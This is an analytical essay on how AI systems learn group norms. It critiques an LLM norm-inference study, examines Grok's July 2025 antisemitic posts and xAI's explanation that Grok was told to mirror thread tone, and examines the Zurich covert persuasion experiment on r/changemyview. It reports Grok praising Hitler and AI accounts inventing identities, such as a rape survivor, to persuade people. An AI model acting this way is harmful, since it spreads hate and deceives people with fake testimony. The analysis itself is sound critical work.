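A model that uses titles in a formal chat may have learned to do so from the chat, or it may have learned in training that formal groups use titles. To exclude the second possibility, Wynn and colleagues chose 48 rules that a model would be unlikely to predict from its training. Ten involve invented words, such as beginning every message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The other 38 are based on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as adding a lightning-bolt emoji, writing fewer than 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice.

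Real groups also enforce rules with no obvious purpose, such as dress codes and forms of greeting. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules" and argue that they are useful. In their formal model, groups with more silly rules do better as long as the rules impose no burden, and in their simulations silly rules make groups more robust and adaptable. They suggest that minor everyday rules give members frequent chances to see whether others still punish breaches. A newcomer therefore can't assume that a pointless-looking convention is optional.

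Some of the 48 are less foreign than intended. "Great question!" and "As an AI language model" are common chatbot phrases, and a model may write three paragraphs without having learned that anyone requires three.

### One round of debate

The group discusses questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Its two established members, both running on OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model, know the rule and always follow it. The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

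Suppose the rule is to include a lightning bolt. All three models first answer the question and explain their reasoning. If the newcomer's message contains a lightning bolt, the members share their reasoning and the newcomer can revise its answer. If it doesn't, each member replies only "No response," however good the newcomer's argument is, and the newcomer gets no hint of what was wrong.

Each debate has three such rounds, and there are 50 questions. On the first question, the newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other. It takes part more often as the questions go on, and by the last question it joins every round.

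Access to the members' reasoning made the newcomer more accurate, and Wynn and colleagues describe this gain as an incentive to learn the rule. But the experiment didn't train the newcomer on its score, so it could improve only by using the record of earlier debates.

### Memory alone and four added modules

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt included its last ten debates, with its own messages and the replies to them. The newcomer rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version using Claude Sonnet, a far more capable Anthropic model, also mostly failed to follow the rule.

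Wynn and colleagues then built four versions of a "normative module", a separate component that reads the record and edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it.

| Module | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Members' conversations | Edits the draft to match their patterns, without stating a rule |
| Infer and edit | Members' conversations | States the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit |
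| Theory of mind | Members' and newcomer's messages | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly they enforce it, then edits |
| Contrastive | Members' conversations and newcomer messages that they refused to answer | States a rule that would explain the difference, then edits |

Newcomers with the modules followed the rules much more often than those with memory alone, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a component devoted to norms. But the comparison doesn't isolate that component, because the prompts also differed. The newcomer with memory alone wasn't told that a hidden rule existed. It was instructed to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others wouldn't engage, which would encourage a model to be friendlier or more persuasive rather than to look for a missing symbol.

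The prompts for three of the modules, by contrast, explained that the members followed a hidden rule. The contrastive module's prompt also suggested that the rule might be "silly" and require certain symbols. In LoSoNA, a much vaguer hint more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Claude Sonnet's failure is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't have inferred the rule. A fairer baseline would add one sentence to the newcomer's prompt, saying that an unstated rule decides who gets an answer.

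### Results by model and type of norm

The model inside the module made a large difference. Averaged across the modules, Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized Google model, followed the rule 68.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5-nano. The type of rule mattered about as much.

| Type of rule | Average rate of following |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
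| Insert an invented word, or begin or end in a set way | About 45% |
| Use a word at least a given number of times | 42% |
| Control the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Use a word exactly a given number of times | 17% |

Many of these failures may have little to do with norms. A model could infer that "true" must appear exactly twice but use it three times, or replace four uses of "and" with "drendal" and miss the fifth. The figures therefore reflect both the ability to infer a rule and the ability to follow it. Measuring how often a module fails when given the correct rule would separate the two.

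Direct edit was the best module, at 61%, probably because it could reproduce patterns without describing them. Infer and edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If a weak model describes the rule wrongly, it will repeat the mistake in every edit. In a trial with six norms, having the theory-of-mind module also estimate what members thought of the newcomer raised its rate of following the rule only from 20.0% to 21.1%.

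Two modules' prompts conflicted with some of the rules. The contrastive module's editing prompt required plain text "with no special characters", although about a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module followed the rule to include a star symbol 79% of the time and the rule to include a star emoji 0% of the time. Wynn and colleagues suggest that such reversals come from how models split text, which patterns they have already learned and what they happened to see earlier. The ban on special characters is a simpler explanation for at least some of the zeros. The theory-of-mind module's prompt said to ignore message length, and Wynn and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that this can't have helped with rules about length.

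Other reversals are harder to explain. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when the rule required that word instead. These are practically the same task, so the result for any single norm is unreliable.

### Habits that nobody enforced

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members their own habits. A member might always include a star, for example, while the group enforced only the lightning bolt. Members never refused to answer a message because it had no star. Copying a habit that no norm requires is over-imitation, and the researchers measured how often the newcomer copied at least one such habit.

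Models that followed the norm better also over-imitated more. Many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which take sanctions into account, copied habits somewhat less.

In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, while a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" were only members' habits. The theory-of-mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. Its output also gave each an unsupported purpose, such as marking paragraphs with lightning bolts and secondary points with stars. In another case, the star was the real norm, but the contrastive module inferred that everyone had to write "velmish" and omitted the star. Both modules inferred the wrong rule, so the errors did not come from poor editing.

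The comparison between copying and norm-following is a little unfair because the newcomer in the lightning-bolt example had one norm to follow but three habits to copy, and copying any of them counted as over-imitation. If it picked up each of the four features independently 40% of the time, it would follow the norm in 40% of interactions and over-imitate in 78%. A newcomer might also use an ordinary word like "side" without copying anyone.

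The direct-edit module's over-imitation is especially weak evidence of poor judgement, because it was prompted to make the draft consistent with members' communication patterns, and a star that appears in many members' messages is one of those patterns. The contrastive module's mistakes are more informative because it was prompted to identify the rule that people are excluded for breaking.

### Why compliant messages can't reveal the rule

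Suppose every message from the members contains both a lightning bolt and a star. The group might require the lightning bolt, the star or both. Members' reactions to a newcomer would depend on which rule they enforce.

| Newcomer's message contains | If the rule is the lightning bolt | If the rule is the star | If the rule is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Members answer | Members answer | Members answer |
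| Neither | "No response." | "No response." | "No response." |
| Lightning bolt only | Members answer | "No response." | "No response." |
| Star only | "No response." | Members answer | "No response." |

Another thousand messages from members with both symbols wouldn't help, because all three rules predict the same thing. Most of a newcomer's early failures wouldn't help either, since they would contain neither symbol. Even the contrastive module can't tell which missing symbol caused the refusals if the accepted messages have both symbols and the refused ones have neither.

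The newcomer needs to see how members respond to a message that has only one of the two. If members answer a message that has a lightning bolt but no star, nobody requires the star. The Knight essay makes the same point about unwritten norms in general, that an observer has to look at what people do without being punished as well as what they avoid or get punished for.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from this kind of contrast. Each agent saw every sanction in its group and used them to train a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents were also motivated to punish what the group punished, and norms emerged among them. In the debate experiment, the members never broke the rule, so the only sanctions the newcomer could learn from were refusals of its own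 messages.

Wynn and colleagues' newcomers probably had some useful evidence about habits. Habits belonged to individual members, so if one member used stars and the other didn't, the second member's messages showed that the group tolerated messages without stars. But the theory-of-mind module received the messages without sender labels, which made this harder to notice.

A newcomer could also experiment. Suppose it has an accepted message containing a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish", and exactly one of them is required. It could leave out two, see whether members still answer, and then identify the required one with one more message. If the rule might combine several features, the newcomer could leave out each in turn, which would take four messages, and a series of 50 debates leaves plenty of room for that.

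Each of the four modules edits the draft to fit the norms it has inferred or the patterns in the record, and none deliberately experiments. A module that treats all four features as necessary will therefore keep including them, the members will keep answering, and nothing will contradict that assumption. Wynn and colleagues leave the question of when to gather evidence to later work. They suggest that future systems should consider whether members would still have punished a message if it had lacked a particular feature.

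### Making imitation costly

Adding an unnecessary star does the newcomer no harm, so copying everything is sensible if the goal is only to get an answer. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that identified the sonnet as optional could skip it and use the space for its answer.

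Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, lost more than half of both in every module. Both fell especially sharply for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier test. Wynn and colleagues infer from this that the models kept copying even though it hurt their performance.

That is a plausible explanation, but long habits also make the norm harder to find. A lightning bolt stands out in a short answer and is easier to miss after 14 lines of verse, even for a model that wouldn't write a sonnet itself. Several of the habits, such as twelve numbered steps or a bulleted list, were also ordinary ways of working through a problem, and a model might use them to help answer the exam question. Running the same test without the word limit would show how much of the fall was due to distraction. The limit may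 not have been new, since the newcomer's prompt, which the appendix presents as part of the general set-up, already includes a limit of fewer than 200 words.

### Comparison with children

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also over-imitate, but more selectively. In a typical experiment, an adult gets a toy out of a box and includes a step that plainly does nothing, such as tapping the lid. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe how most children copy the useless step and often criticise a puppet that leaves it out. The children seem to understand the step as part of how everyone should do it. Wynn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied useless actions less when copying meant a material loss.

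Children are also selective about whom they copy. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds two people building a tower in slightly different ways. The children were more willing to copy the person who had earlier used tools in the conventional way.

Children look more like the models in other experiments. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, three-year-olds inferred a norm from an action that nobody had presented as required, and then enforced it on others.

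The closest parallel to the debate experiment is *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014). Three-year-olds watched four adults open a container by a slow and partly pointless method, and a fifth adult open it by a faster one. The four then responded to the fifth with approval, disapproval or neither. The children preferred the majority's method regardless of the response, so they relied on what people did and made little use of what people approved of. With only 11 children in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of approval.

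*Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that adults as well as children copied useless actions when they didn't know they were in an experiment. One explanation it discusses is that people copy everything at first, then drop what proves unnecessary as they gain experience. The modules copied well but had no reliable way to identify what was unnecessary.

It is hard to generalize about how selective children are, because studies differ in tasks, rewards and instructions, and many would give the same score to a child who taps once and one who taps five times (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026, *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*). Wynn and colleagues tested no human participants, so we don't know how well a person would do with two members, several strange habits and "No response." as the only feedback.

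### How far the conclusion extends

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are good at mimicry but cannot recognise which behaviour a group enforces. Their evidence shows that the modules they built often fail to do so, which is a warning to anyone who plans to fit an agent to a group by showing it examples. The evidence supports their broader claim about current AI systems much less well.

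The newcomer's small size is a less serious objection than the size of the module's model, because the module infers the rule and edits the message. The paper's breakdown by model covers Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5-nano, all far weaker than the best models available in late 2026. A stronger model would probably follow isolated norms better, as Gemma did. Whether it would copy fewer habits is harder to predict, because the models that followed norms best in these experiments also copied the most habits.

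Real newcomers can use their general knowledge of groups to tell norms from habits, but that knowledge doesn't help with artificial norms such as lightning bolts and stars. Someone who joins a group chat where one person types in lowercase and everyone avoids politics can guess that the first is a personal quirk and the second might be a rule. Wynn and colleagues needed artificial norms to isolate learning from prior knowledge, but using them makes the task harder than joining most real groups. In other ways the task was easier, because the members, like SCENE's, were models that enforced their rule more consistently than people do.

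These differences help explain why Jacniacki and Bilski found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted better in SCENE. The norms there were familiar, so a model could choose among conventions it already knew. SCENE's members also sometimes said which norm had been broken, and an apology could count as a repair. In the debate experiment, a newcomer who apologized without a lightning bolt would get "No response" again. The smaller open-weight models struggled to learn from examples in SCENE too, so the two sets of results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest.

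SCENE didn't measure whether models copied members' harmless habits, so Claude could have done well on it and still imitated members too much. Jacniacki and Bilski could test this by giving one simulated member a quirk the others don't share, such as typing only in lowercase, and checking whether Claude adopts it along with the norm.

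## Grok in July 2025: an assistant that followed the posts around it

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI later explained that old instructions had made Grok follow the tone of the posts it was answering. If that explanation is right, Grok's social grounding came from whoever was in the thread. Imitation seems to have done far more damage here than in most of Wynn and colleagues' debates, where a newcomer that copied too much at worst added an unnecessary star.

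### From announcement to apology

People on X call Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in the same thread, where anyone can read the answer.

| Date in 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI adds lines about media bias and political correctness to Grok's published instructions |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update brings back old instructions |
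| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the bad replies and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches off @grok on X |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and explains |

The edits of 6 July changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before users' messages. According to PolitiFact, the edits told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new wording.

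Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) describes posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain, and explained how to break into a user's house. The best-known exchange concerned an account with a common Jewish surname that had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. The account was probably fake, according to the Daily Dot. Grok made an insinuation about the surname and, when a user asked what it meant, explained the antisemitic meme behind the remark. A user then asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the matter, and Grok named Hitler, Jewish Insider reported.

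By that evening, the Grok account had announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). On Saturday, xAI gave a fuller explanation and apologized for what it called "horrific behavior" (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, CNN).

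### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI's statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, traces the problem to an update of code that runs before the language model does. As a side effect, the update added 11 retired instructions to the bot's prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, which in this case means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies stop.

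xAI blamed three of the 11. One told Grok to be blunt and not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information that was already in the post.

Suppose someone posts a hostile message and someone else calls Grok. Grok's prompt then contains the earlier posts and an instruction to match their tone. A refusal or a dry correction would fit the thread badly and wouldn't be very engaging. According to xAI, Grok therefore prioritized following the earlier posts over responding responsibly, and reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next time someone calls it, it has an even more hostile example to match. The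 rule against repetition may have made this worse, because a reply that has to match an extremist post without restating it may well be more extreme.

Musk's first explanation was similar. He described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

### Tone mirroring in a larger sample

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that Grok imitates the users it replies to. Its dataset contains 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three annotators read the flagged replies and attributed them mainly to users asking Grok to play a character or to Grok picking up a user's hostile language.

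In one example, a user asks why a dead animal's feet are moving in boiling water, then swears at Grok. Grok copies the user's style, answering in profane slang, but still gives a scientific explanation of what heat does to muscle proteins. In July, Grok seems to have copied users' opinions as well. An instruction to reflect both the tone and the context of a post doesn't limit a model to copying the tone.

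Another reply in the collection, an insulting one about a deleted Pentagon web page, refers to 17 March as "today". Grok could evidently be abusive almost four months before the update, though insults are much less extreme than praising Hitler.

The collection can't show how common the July posts were. It covers 8 July but contains no replies that the software classed as attacks on someone's identity. Migliarini and colleagues were collecting only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, so they would have collected roughly 450 from the period of the update. They also couldn't recover posts that X had already deleted, and they treat their figure as a lower bound. The software may also not class an insinuation about a surname as toxic, since it needn't contain a slur.

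### Why a thread is a poor sample of a group

Chandrasekharan and colleagues needed millions of removed comments to describe subreddits' norms. In *@GrokSet*, by contrast, the most common thread length was three messages, and Grok wrote at least one of them. That leaves at most two messages from strangers, which give almost no evidence of what X's users accept.

A thread is also not a random sample of posts, which is a bigger problem than the small number of messages. Suppose that 2% of the posts on some subject are extremist. If Grok read five posts on that subject chosen at random, the chance that most were extremist would be about 1 in 13,000. In a thread, however, one person can write all five posts, or five friends can write one each, and the group then appears to agree completely. Reading more of the same thread wouldn't help, because the same people would have written the rest.

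The person who calls Grok also chooses the moment and the question. Someone who asks which 20th-century figure should deal with a person with a Jewish surname probably has an answer in mind. Poisoning DGRO's archive would take dozens of planted replies, but one or two posts in a thread may be enough to steer Grok.

A thread also contains little evidence of disapproval. People who dislike it can scroll past, and those who object may do so hours later or somewhere else. The sanctions against Grok came mostly from outside the threads, through press coverage, complaints from politicians and the deletion of posts. Grok may also get less correction than a person would, since its posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than those of people in the same conversation. At best, then, it could learn from a thread what people there usually post, but not whether most users would be appalled.

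Grok misidentified norms by treating the tone of a thread as a group's standard, when many of those threads did not come from any group. Even a model that learned a stable community's norms accurately would need fixed limits.

### Political correctness as an explanation

The published prompt had changed only a day or two before the old instructions returned, so the new lines about political correctness may have contributed. Such lines can shift Grok's opinions even when it has no thread to imitate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which, after the 6 July edit, Grok associated the left with more political violence. By 11 July, further edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, although it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

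The timing gives this explanation some support. According to the Daily Dot, users found strange replies from as early as 5 July, which an update on the night of 7 July can't have caused. But those replies weren't necessarily antisemitic, and the earliest also came a day before the prompt edit.

Some evidence suggests that the published prompt was not the only cause. xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt after the incident, but the prompt for Grok 4, released on 9 July, allowed such claims if they were well supported, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports. Grok 4 did not produce a comparable wave of posts in the following days. It was a different model, so the comparison is rough.

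In Polish, Grok attacked the prime minister, Donald Tusk, in obscene terms, but it also attacked the right-wing party that opposes him. This fits a bot that follows the lead of the people questioning it better than one that has simply moved to the right.

The two explanations overlap in any case, because one of the three instructions that xAI blamed was itself about offending politically correct people.

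### The model's training and its sources

xAI maintained that the language model was not at fault. In an August letter to lawmakers, obtained by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that nobody had changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. Other services that used the same model were unaffected.

On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Lim denied that a change to the model set off the incident, while Musk was complaining about what the model had already learned. Both can be true, because new instructions can bring out a tendency that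 a model already has.

Training must have contributed to Grok's behavior. None of the 11 instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok either learned the antisemitic memes in training or found them in the posts it read. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which suggests they came from training, though a post can set a hostile tone without asking for anything.

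On 21 June, Musk invited X users to post "divisive facts" for training Grok, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). There is less reason to blame training on the replies, because the incident came only 17 days later and Lim's denial would cover any such training.

*No Grok No*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that retrieval may matter more than the prompt. Grok often looks up a few sources before it answers, so a partisan source can produce a partisan answer regardless of the instructions. Following a thread has the same weakness, but here a search engine selects the text Grok relies on.

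Grok's explanation that Musk had loosened its filters is weak evidence of what changed. A model can't reliably report how its developers changed it, and many people on X were already making the same claim.

### What outsiders can and can't check

The model alone probably didn't cause the incident, since the same model behaved differently elsewhere. It is unclear how much each of the other causes contributed, because too many things changed together. The new prompt lines and the old instructions arrived within about two days of each other. The posts stopped when xAI switched off the whole bot, which would have stopped them whatever the cause. By the time Grok returned to normal, xAI had removed both the old instructions and the permission for politically incorrect claims.

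xAI's ablations are the best evidence for its account, but the statement gives no results from them. It also doesn't mention whether the lines of 6 July were still in the prompt during the tests. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, found that the line about not being afraid to offend did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. People who had read every published version would therefore still have missed one of the three instructions that xAI held responsible.

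If these instructions are "deprecated", Grok presumably ran on them at some point, and xAI hasn't explained why they didn't cause the same trouble then. They may have caused it less visibly, or they may have been harmful only in combination with a newer model or prompt. xAI could settle much of this by replaying the same threads with and without each set of instructions, on Grok and on another company's model, and publishing the replies.

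### Repairs and later failures

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and tested it on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It also added monitoring and new checks before release, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. Replaying the old threads is a sensible test, but it can't show how Grok will respond to a provocation that nobody has tried yet.

In May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, xAI promised to prevent anyone from modifying prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, senators asked what had come of this promise. A review of deliberate edits might not have caught the July problem, because the instructions came in through other code.

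A related failure appeared within a week. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. When users asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Willison records that on 15 July xAI added instructions telling Grok to reason independently and not to trust the web or X about its own identity. The restriction on sources covers only questions about Grok's identity, and Grok still has to rely on posts to answer many other questions, including those about breaking news.

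IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users again got Grok to repeat inflammatory text, this time from their own profiles. Prompt injection means hiding instructions or other text in material that a model reads, so that the model acts on it. Grok still gave too much weight to strangers' text, a weakness similar to the one in July 2025, though the old tone instruction was probably not the cause this time.

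*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three months later, Grok publicly criticised Musk for being friendly with a Nazi on X. The reply shows that Grok doesn't always side with extremists or with its owner. It is weak evidence that Grok has become more independent of the people who prompt it, because a critical question about Musk could also have steered the reply.

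## The r/changemyview experiment: community approval used without consent

The subreddit r/changemyview offers a model much better evidence of what people approve of than the tone of whoever is in a thread, which Grok adopted. Its almost four million users post opinions they accept may be flawed, and others argue against them. Posters award a delta (∆) to replies that convince them to reconsider. In April 2025, the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling anyone. The researchers had trained one of their models on comments that had earned deltas.

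### What a delta measures

A delta is easier to interpret than an upvote because one known person awards it to a specific comment for a stated reason. It also depends less on how many people saw the comment. But it records only that an argument changed the poster's mind. A poster can award a delta to a comment that uses an invented statistic, or not award one to an accurate, civil comment because their mind was already made up.

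Deltas are also a poor guide to how easily AI could sway people who haven't asked for an argument. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The r/changemyview experiment is closer to the open conversation because the posters had invited arguments, although the AI accounts hid that they were AI.

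### Three kinds of AI comment

According to the draft abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen replies for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted them after a delay of at least ten minutes.

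In the Personalization condition, another model also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.

| Condition | Basis for the reply | Models | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post and guesses about its author | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 18.0% | 13–25% |
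| Generic | The post alone | The same three | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | Fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas | GPT-4o only | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

These rates cover 478 posts. The researchers had commented on 1,061, but they left out posts that later disappeared from the subreddit.

Later totals put the rate of deltas per comment at 7.7%, about half the draft's overall rate. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The comment total probably includes comments under deleted posts, which had less chance of earning deltas. The AI comments still did better than the human baseline, but the margin depends on which posts are counted.

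### Why training on deltas may not have helped

The community-trained model earned deltas only about half as often as the generic models, though the draft describes it as "slightly behind" the others. Judging from the published intervals, each condition had about 160 posts, so the comparison is roughly 14 deltas against 27. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

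The two conditions also differed in which models wrote the drafts, not only in training. In the generic condition, the judge could choose among drafts from three models, whereas in the community condition every draft came from one fine-tuned GPT-4o. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the choice of models rather than the training. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running an unmodified GPT-4o on its own, with the same judge.

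Even so, this kind of training may work less well than hoped. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on winning comments. Winning and losing comments in the same thread share a topic and often a style, so a model trained only on winners will mostly learn how members write. Kumar and colleagues had a similar result with ComPO, where naming the subreddit did little until the model also learned which replies were less preferred.

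The generic models were also already more persuasive than nearly everyone they could have learned from. Their success rate would have put them in the 98th percentile of individual users, and the community-trained model's in the 88th. Training GPT-4o to imitate human delta winners may have made it less persuasive, closer to a good human commenter.

Training models directly for persuasion has worked better elsewhere. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* that it raised models' persuasiveness by up to 51%. The Zurich result is therefore some evidence against imitating approved comments, but it doesn't show whether a model could learn more from deltas by another method.

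It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned model sounded more like a member, because the archive of AI comments doesn't show which condition produced each one. Reddit let the moderators release the archive after the disclosure, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* Overall, the comments differed from members' usual style. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, whereas earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the subreddit made no claim to authority.

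Jaidka and Ahmed also consider it unusual that 93% of the AI comments contained disagreement. This is less persuasive because the subreddit requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. Their figures for human comments also come from other studies, not from the same threads.

### A rule that deltas couldn't teach

The subreddit bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated content, as Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A model could not learn this ban from any number of deltas, because posters had awarded them to people, or at least to accounts they took for people. According to the draft, the fine-tuning was meant to match the community's "implicit norms", but the ban was explicit, and the researchers acknowledged breaking it in their note to the moderators.

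Copying successful comments can also produce false testimony. Jaidka and Ahmed report that when human members of r/changemyview claim authority, they rely more often on their own experience than on outside sources. A nurse's description of working night shifts gives readers some evidence about night shifts, but the same sentence written by a model is fake evidence, even though the style is right.

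The AI accounts claimed a personal identity or experience in 42.9% of the archived comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that described being a victim of statutory rape at 15, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder suggests that these identities belonged to the personalization condition. But the draft says that condition used guesses about the poster, not an invented identity for the commenter, and we can't tell from the archive which models made the claims.

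Inventions like these make the deltas harder to interpret. A poster who reconsidered because of a survivor's story might have withheld the delta if they had known the survivor didn't exist. The poster approved of a comment from a particular kind of person, and that approval doesn't extend to the same words from a model.

The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's vote-based measure of reputation, so most methods that learn from votes or acceptance would have treated their comments as a good fit for the community. Members objected only after they learned that language models had written them. If Reddit had left the comments up, a developer who later trained a model on the subreddit's deltas would also have trained it on the Zurich models' output.

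The draft reports that users never suspected AI, and treats this as a sign of how well AI-run accounts could blend in. However, the researchers told users that they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit's own systems had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, meaning that other people could no longer see their posts. These bans were in effect penalties from the platform, but the researchers treated them as a technical obstacle and continued the experiment with the remaining 13 accounts.

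### The case for not asking

In their note to the moderators, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers wrote that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules. They also pointed out that people on r/changemyview ask for opposing arguments. In replies to users, they argued that paid participants who know they are in an experiment don't behave like people who encounter a malicious bot.

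This last argument has some merit. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion threatens democracy, so results from artificial settings can be misleading. But Kalla's study tested covert persuasion over eight weeks with a purpose-built chatbot, without sending fake members into an existing community. People can also consent to a study without learning everything about it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI.

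Neither design would have shown how deltas work in a live forum. The researchers needed r/changemyview itself for that, which made the moderators' permission more important. The moderators said they would have refused. An expected refusal is a reason to study something else or somewhere else, and it doesn't make asking impractical.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may go ahead without individual consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Participants must also learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Separately, she says research in a community needs the consent of whoever is responsible for that community, as a study in a school needs the school's. Hurst thinks the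 moderators had that role.

The experiment's clearest failure by these standards was its lack of permission. Hurst also thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category, though she admits an ethics committee might not have foreseen this. The researchers were also slow to disclose the experiment. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the community learned of it on 26 April.

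### Reading a community's records and using them to address it

The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data and help. They objected that the Zurich researchers had manipulated members instead of only observing data, and they contrasted the study with OpenAI's work, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the subreddit.

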